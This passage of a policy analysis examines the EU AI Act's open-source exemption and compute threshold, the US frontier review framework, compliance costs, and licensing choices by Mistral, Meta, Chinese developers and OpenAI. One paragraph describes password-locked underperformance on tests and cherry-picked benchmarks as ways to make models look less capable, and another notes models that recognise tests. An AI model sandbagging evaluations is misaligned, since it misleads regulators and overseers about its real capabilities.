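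Gomes would move controls into hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running and an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In principle, this could restrain misuse after a model is released, which none of the other proposals can do. But it would not cover chips people already own, and it raises questions about surveillance.

The most workable approach would use the licence to decide which developers get relief from paperwork, and compute to decide which must notify the regulator early and test their models. The test results, measured against a fixed level of danger, should then decide which models are subject to safety duties. The EU could move some way towards this without new legislation, because the Commission can already add benchmarks to the criteria for systemic risk. It would still need tests that developers can't game and that models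 can't recognise as tests, and neither problem has a good solution yet.

### The opposite rule in the United States

The White House briefed AI companies on 4 August 2026 about a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models and explicitly states that it does not restrict them after release. The government did not plan to publish the text.

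*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption from US review as covering open models made by US companies. The distinction hardly matters for Chinese models, because their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

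The US framework almost reverses the EU's approach, in which an open licence can exempt a developer from paperwork but never from a safety duty. Under the US framework, publishing a model's weights exempts it from the safety review altogether, and the licence doesn't seem to matter. Pre-release testing is most valuable for models that nobody can withdraw afterwards, so the exemption covers the models that most need the review.

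Exempting open models from government testing has some merit. Open models have lagged behind closed ones, so testing the best closed models gives a government a few months' warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. An exemption also helps smaller US companies compete with Chinese developers. But the warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and it would disappear if an open model took the lead. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the exemption also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, objects that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, TechCentral.ie reports.

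The US exemption for open models may not last. Officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Xinhua reported that open models exempt at first might face review later if their capabilities increased sharply. Such reviews would bring the US closer to a test based on capability.

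## How the exemption shapes what developers release and train

The exemption gives a developer reason to change how it licenses or trains a model only if the change costs less than it saves. Below the systemic-risk threshold, an exempt developer avoids some documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, having to appoint a representative. Crossing the threshold adds much larger costs, because the safety duties start there. On cost alone, the Act should give developers a weak incentive to use permissive licences and a stronger one to keep training compute below 10^25 FLOP or to argue that their model poses no systemic risk. Releases since August 2025 only partly reflect the first incentive and hardly reflect the second.

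### What compliance costs

A fairly detailed estimate comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It prices Parliament's 2023 draft, not the final Act:

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | About €483,000 |
| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
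| Total | About €824,000 | About €981,000 |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.42% |

About €330,000 of the amount in the third row is for a quality management system, which the final Act doesn't require of model providers. Documentation accounts for only €20,000 to €30,000, which The Future Society took from the Commission's 2021 estimate for a high-risk AI system. Documenting a general-purpose model might cost somewhat more. Testing a model at the systemic-risk threshold would cost about €620,000, at least 20 times as much as the documentation that the exemption removes.

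The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had an interest in showing that compliance is cheap. But its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a second external evaluation after the model fails the first, tend to raise the estimate. The estimate leaves out incident reporting, securing the model's weights and the cost of a delayed release, and it predates the Code of Practice.

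The percentages are now more out of date than the euro amounts, because The Future Society assumed that developers buy their own chips and invest €234 million in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Renting enough chips to train such a model would now cost roughly $11 million, and the €620,000 for testing would add 6% or 7% to that. The real share is lower because developers also pay for staff and data. Still, testing costs don't fall when chips get cheaper, so the threshold becomes a greater burden on small companies each year.

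Yew and colleagues cite a much higher estimate, that the Act raises development costs by up to 17%. That increase is plausible for a small application but not for a model that costs tens of millions to build.

### Who gains from the exemption

The exemption mainly benefits small companies outside the EU that release only open models. A US developer that already sells a closed model in the EU must have a representative anyway, and one representative is enough however many models it releases. It also has staff who write documentation, so the exemption saves it very little on an additional open model. A French developer would not need a representative even without the exemption.

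Even that company could easily earn more from a restrictive licence than it saves through the exemption. Suppose documentation would cost it €30,000 and a representative €50,000 a year. If a restrictive licence let it sell one large customer a commercial licence for €100,000, it would come out ahead without the exemption.

For a bigger company, the potential loss is even larger relative to the savings. Cornelißen lists Mistral Large 4 at $2.10 per million output tokens and 161 tokens a second. At that price and speed, a thousand customers generating text continuously would bring in $35,000, roughly the cost of the documentation, in a little over a day. If a permissive licence let a cloud company take those customers, Mistral would lose far more than the exemption could save it.

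### Ways to reduce the duties

Yew and colleagues sort legal avoidance into three tiers. A company can stay outside the Act's scope, arrange to qualify for an exemption, or get its model into a category with lighter duties. Their example of the third is Chrysler, which designed a small vehicle in 2001 so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck rather than a passenger car.

Not every response to the Act is avoidance. A company that switches to Apache 2.0 to get the exemption is doing what lawmakers hoped for. The main options are:

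| Response | Effect under the Act | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt Apache 2.0 or MIT | Ends the documentation duties and the need for a representative, below the threshold | Licence income, and customers lost to other hosts |
| Keep the best model closed | No exemption, but the developer can still restrict the model if something goes wrong | Customers who want to run the model themselves |
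| Publish the weights months after the API | No exemption until publication | Goodwill among developers |
| Exclude the EU | Ends the developer's duties, if the exclusion is clear | European customers |
| Train a sparse or distilled model | Lowers the compute that counts | Very little, since such models are also cheaper to run |
| Divide training between companies | Might leave each company below its threshold | Control over the model |

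Because high-impact capabilities are relative to the most advanced models, a developer that delays release until stronger models appear has a better legal case that its own model poses no systemic risk.

Dividing the training to stay under the threshold isn't easy. If a parent company trains a model to just under the threshold and has a subsidiary finish it, the Commission would very likely treat the result as one model, since the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that have a model developed for them. Two independent firms could exploit the gap between the one-third rule and the systemic-risk threshold, but the first would have to trust the second with its product. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a company could spread training over many devices and then claim that it couldn't measure the compute. This excuse looks weak because the Commission expects an estimate before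 training starts.

Developers could also make a model look less capable than it is. They could choose benchmarks on which it does badly, or train it to underperform on tests unless someone enters a password, which researchers have done with GPT-4 and Claude. The password method would be risky with open weights, because thousands of people will retrain the model and might bring out the hidden ability.

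### Mistral between Apache 2.0 and revenue caps

Mistral should respond to EU law more than most developers, because it is French, has signed the Code of Practice and can't easily avoid a fine. Its small models have moved towards more open licences, as predicted. It released Ministral 8B under a research licence in 2024. It released the next generation's 8B model, along with the rest of the Mistral 3 family, under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, four months after Chapter V began to apply (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025).

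In January 2025, Mistral promised to move its general-purpose models back to Apache 2.0, ten days after DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and six months before the Commission explained which licences qualify for the exemption. Mistral knew by then that the Act contained an exemption, so the law may have played some part, but competition from free Chinese models explains the timing better.

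The licences of Mistral's larger models show no steady trend. Mistral released Large 3 under an Apache 2.0 licence, and in the same month released its coding model Devstral 2 with a revenue cap. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds* lists the later Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence too. Large 4 has no revenue cap, but its licence restricts companies that sell hosted access to models.

The wording of these licences suggests that Mistral wanted to protect its sales. The Devstral 2 licence directs companies above the cap to Mistral AI's sales address or its hosted service. The Large 4 licence lets manufacturers of any size use the model internally but restricts every cloud company that might undercut Mistral's API. If Mistral cared mainly about European paperwork, it would have no reason to treat these two kinds of company differently.

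Large 4 is weak evidence about the exemption, because it is probably above the systemic-risk threshold and wouldn't qualify for the exemption even under Apache 2.0. Devstral 2 would be better evidence if it is below the threshold, since Mistral would then have given up an available exemption so it could charge large companies. Mistral hasn't published the training compute needed to confirm this.

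Limited computing power and customer demand also explain much of what Mistral trains and releases. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company used its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, which its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". A sparse model makes sense on a cluster that size regardless of the law. Stock also said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for continuity, because they fear losing access to closed models. This gives Mistral a reason, unrelated to Article 53, to publish weights.

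### Meta from Llama to Muse

Meta never qualified for the exemption with Llama 3 or Llama 4, because both licences contain disqualifying terms. It then changed course twice:

- In April 2026 it released the first model in its new Muse Spark series without publishing the weights.
- In August it released a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 with no user ceiling, according to the German software firm Gosign.
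- In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and had not decided whether to publish its weights, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported.
- On 15 October it published the weights of the older version 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open.

At first sight, this is the pattern the Act should produce. The small model's licence qualifies for the exemption, the large open model's licence probably doesn't, and the strongest models stay closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary.

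Meta has not decided whether to release the weights of version 1.3, which Constantin discusses alongside the exemption's exclusion of frontier models. But that exclusion gives Meta no reason to keep version 1.3 closed. If the model poses systemic risk, Meta has the full set of duties whether or not it publishes the weights. The safety duties are a more plausible influence. A developer can more easily show that a model's risks are acceptable if it can monitor users and withdraw access, which could make a company more likely to keep its best model private.

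Meta also has commercial reasons to keep its newest model private and publish an older one. It can charge for the best version while outside developers build tools around the free one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, which implies that some have to pay. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has cited security and performance, but companies rarely give their full reasons in public.

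The licence for Muse Glimmer is better evidence that the exemption influences developers, since Meta dropped the kind of user limit that the Commission treats as disqualifying. But competition could also explain that decision, because companies choosing a small model in 2026 had many Apache 2.0 alternatives and a user limit would have put some of them off. Meta also sells closed models in Europe, so it would have needed a representative regardless of Glimmer's licence.

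*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) mentions that Meta also declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. But when Meta withheld its multimodal models from Europe in 2024, it complained mainly about how data protection law applied to training on Europeans' posts. The open-source exemption doesn't affect that law, so a broader exemption would not have solved the problem.

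### Chinese developers and permissive licences

Chinese developers use licences that qualify for the exemption more than other developers do. IntuitionLabs lists the largest Qwen3 models, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M1 under unmodified Apache 2.0 or MIT terms. Most of these came out before August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence that January. The practice therefore began before the Act's duties applied and before the Commission published its guidelines.

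Of these companies, only MiniMax appears to have published a training summary, which the Act still requires for exempt models. The others probably didn't choose their licences with Article 53(2) in mind, since a company trying to reduce its European duties would be expected to meet those that remain. However, the deadline for older models hasn't passed.

Other motives are easier to identify. A permissive licence helps an unfamiliar company win users abroad, some of whom would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese API. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when more people use AI models of any kind. Yew and colleagues mention a harsher version of this motive, sometimes called "AI dumping", in which a large firm gives models away so that rivals can't make money from theirs.

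Moonshot, by contrast, tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3. K3 is very probably above the systemic-risk threshold, where an open licence no longer brings any exemption under the Act, so Moonshot gave up no exemption by making the change. Any company would also be expected to tighten its licence once its model was good enough for others to profit from hosting it.

Chip supply is the strongest rival explanation for how these Chinese companies train their models. US export controls limit their access to the best chips, so they have had to get more from less compute. DeepSeek released its sparse V3 model in December 2024, months before Chapter V applied. Chinese companies would have wanted efficient models even without the EU's threshold.

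### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after Chapter V began to apply. The larger version has an Apache 2.0 licence and appears to be below the compute threshold, so it looks designed for the exemption.

The release date of gpt-oss suggests that OpenAI's duties for the model weren't a major concern. If OpenAI had published the weights before 2 August 2025, it would have had until August 2027 to comply, but it released them a few days later and lost that grace period. The duties wouldn't have been onerous anyway, because OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5 in Europe and needed documentation and a representative for that.

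Competition is a better explanation. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy. OpenAI also had a practical reason for the model's size, since it designed the larger version to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Apache 2.0 was the obvious licence for a company that wanted developers to adopt its model instead of Qwen or DeepSeek.

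### Whether developers stay under the threshold

When a tax jumps at a fixed income, reported incomes often cluster just below it. If the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had the same effect, developers would train many models with slightly less compute than that. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a cautious developer would aim for about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 were each trained with roughly half the threshold amount of compute, which isn't close enough to suggest that their developers deliberately stayed under it. Three models are also far too few to show whether models cluster just below the threshold, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish 7 × 10^24 FLOP from 11 × 10^24 FLOP.

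The developers' next models are stronger evidence. Moonshot followed Kimi K2.5 with K3, which very probably crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Mistral's Large 4 more likely than not did too. Neither company seems to have treated the threshold as a reason to stop. Even €620,000 of testing costs little compared with releasing a model that earns nothing because it can't compete.

Some developers may instead be disputing the classification. Cornelißen gives Large 4 a score of 26 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at its release, against 32 for GLM-5.3 and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Because Large 4 got less than half the top score, Mistral could reasonably argue that it isn't among the most advanced models. Notifications are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether Mistral has done so.

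A developer that makes this argument has to contradict its own advertising. Mistral AI, for example, presents Large 4 as "advancing the frontier of open models" in coding and cybersecurity. Cornelißen reports that Mistral has also warned that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and that the company plans to tighten its safeguards over the coming months. If Mistral made the argument, the Commission could cite the advertising and the warning as evidence against it.

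The best evidence would be models that companies never released. But a start-up that cancelled a large open model because it couldn't afford the testing probably wouldn't announce the decision, and the model wouldn't appear on any list of releases.

### The first information requests

Developers' incentives also depend on whether anyone checks compliance. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's approach was very cooperative before it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

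TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests followed two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second was aimed particularly at providers that had skipped voluntary talks with the Office or hadn't published a training summary. The website is minor, but its account fits Euractiv's report.

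If that is how the Office chose its targets, the exemption gives developers little protection from scrutiny. It waives documentation that developers would otherwise have kept privately and that the Office could see only by asking for it. Exempt developers must still publish a training summary, which is one of the easiest duties to enforce because anyone can notice when the summary is missing.

Undisclosed compute is much harder to police. The whistleblower tool the Office has launched may help, since an engineer who worked on a training run knows roughly how large it was. This gives companies another reason not to understate their figures.

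### Thirty-six people

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Future Society assumed that a company would need five people working for four months (20 person-months) to internally evaluate a model at the systemic-risk threshold. At that rate, 36 people who did nothing else could evaluate about 21 models a year.

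The true number could be higher, because the Office can hire outside experts and doesn't have to repeat every test. It could also be much lower, since some of the 36 must have other work. Either way, the unit can examine the leading models but not the many smaller ones. A developer with an obscure model and a doubtful licence is unlikely to face an evaluation unless someone complains.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters on 11 September that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission can recall models in extreme cases. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which run on closed models that the company can switch off. The threat of a recall means much less to a developer whose weights are already on thousands of computers, because the developer cannot switch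 off those copies.

### Developers without a representative

A developer outside the EU breaks Article 54 if it needs a representative and doesn't appoint one. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish these appointments, so outsiders can't count the developers that have ignored the rule. The Office can still write to such a developer directly and fine it for not answering.

A fine deters a provider less if the Commission is unlikely to collect it. Suppose a provider that wrongly claims the exemption has a 5% chance of a €1 million fine. For a company in Paris, the expected cost is €50,000, more than the documentation would cost. If the Commission could collect only one in ten such fines from companies with no assets in the EU, the expected cost for such a company in Shenzhen would be €5,000, and it would save money by ignoring the rule.

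In principle, the exemption therefore saves the most work for small foreign developers. These developers also risk the least if they break the rules without it, so they may not bother to change a licence to qualify. Developers that the EU can easily enforce the rules against have more reason to want the exemption, but the larger ones already have documentation staff, so it saves them less.

The Commission has some indirect leverage because it can restrict a model's availability in the EU. That would matter much more to a company that sells API access there than to one that only uploads files. After Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025, anyone in Italy could still download the weights from Hugging Face.

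European customers may have more influence. A bank that builds an open model into a credit-scoring tool has to meet its own obligations under the Act and may refuse a model whose developer doesn't answer questions. If enough customers refused such models, a foreign developer would have a reason to supply documentation even where Article 53(2) exempts it from doing so.
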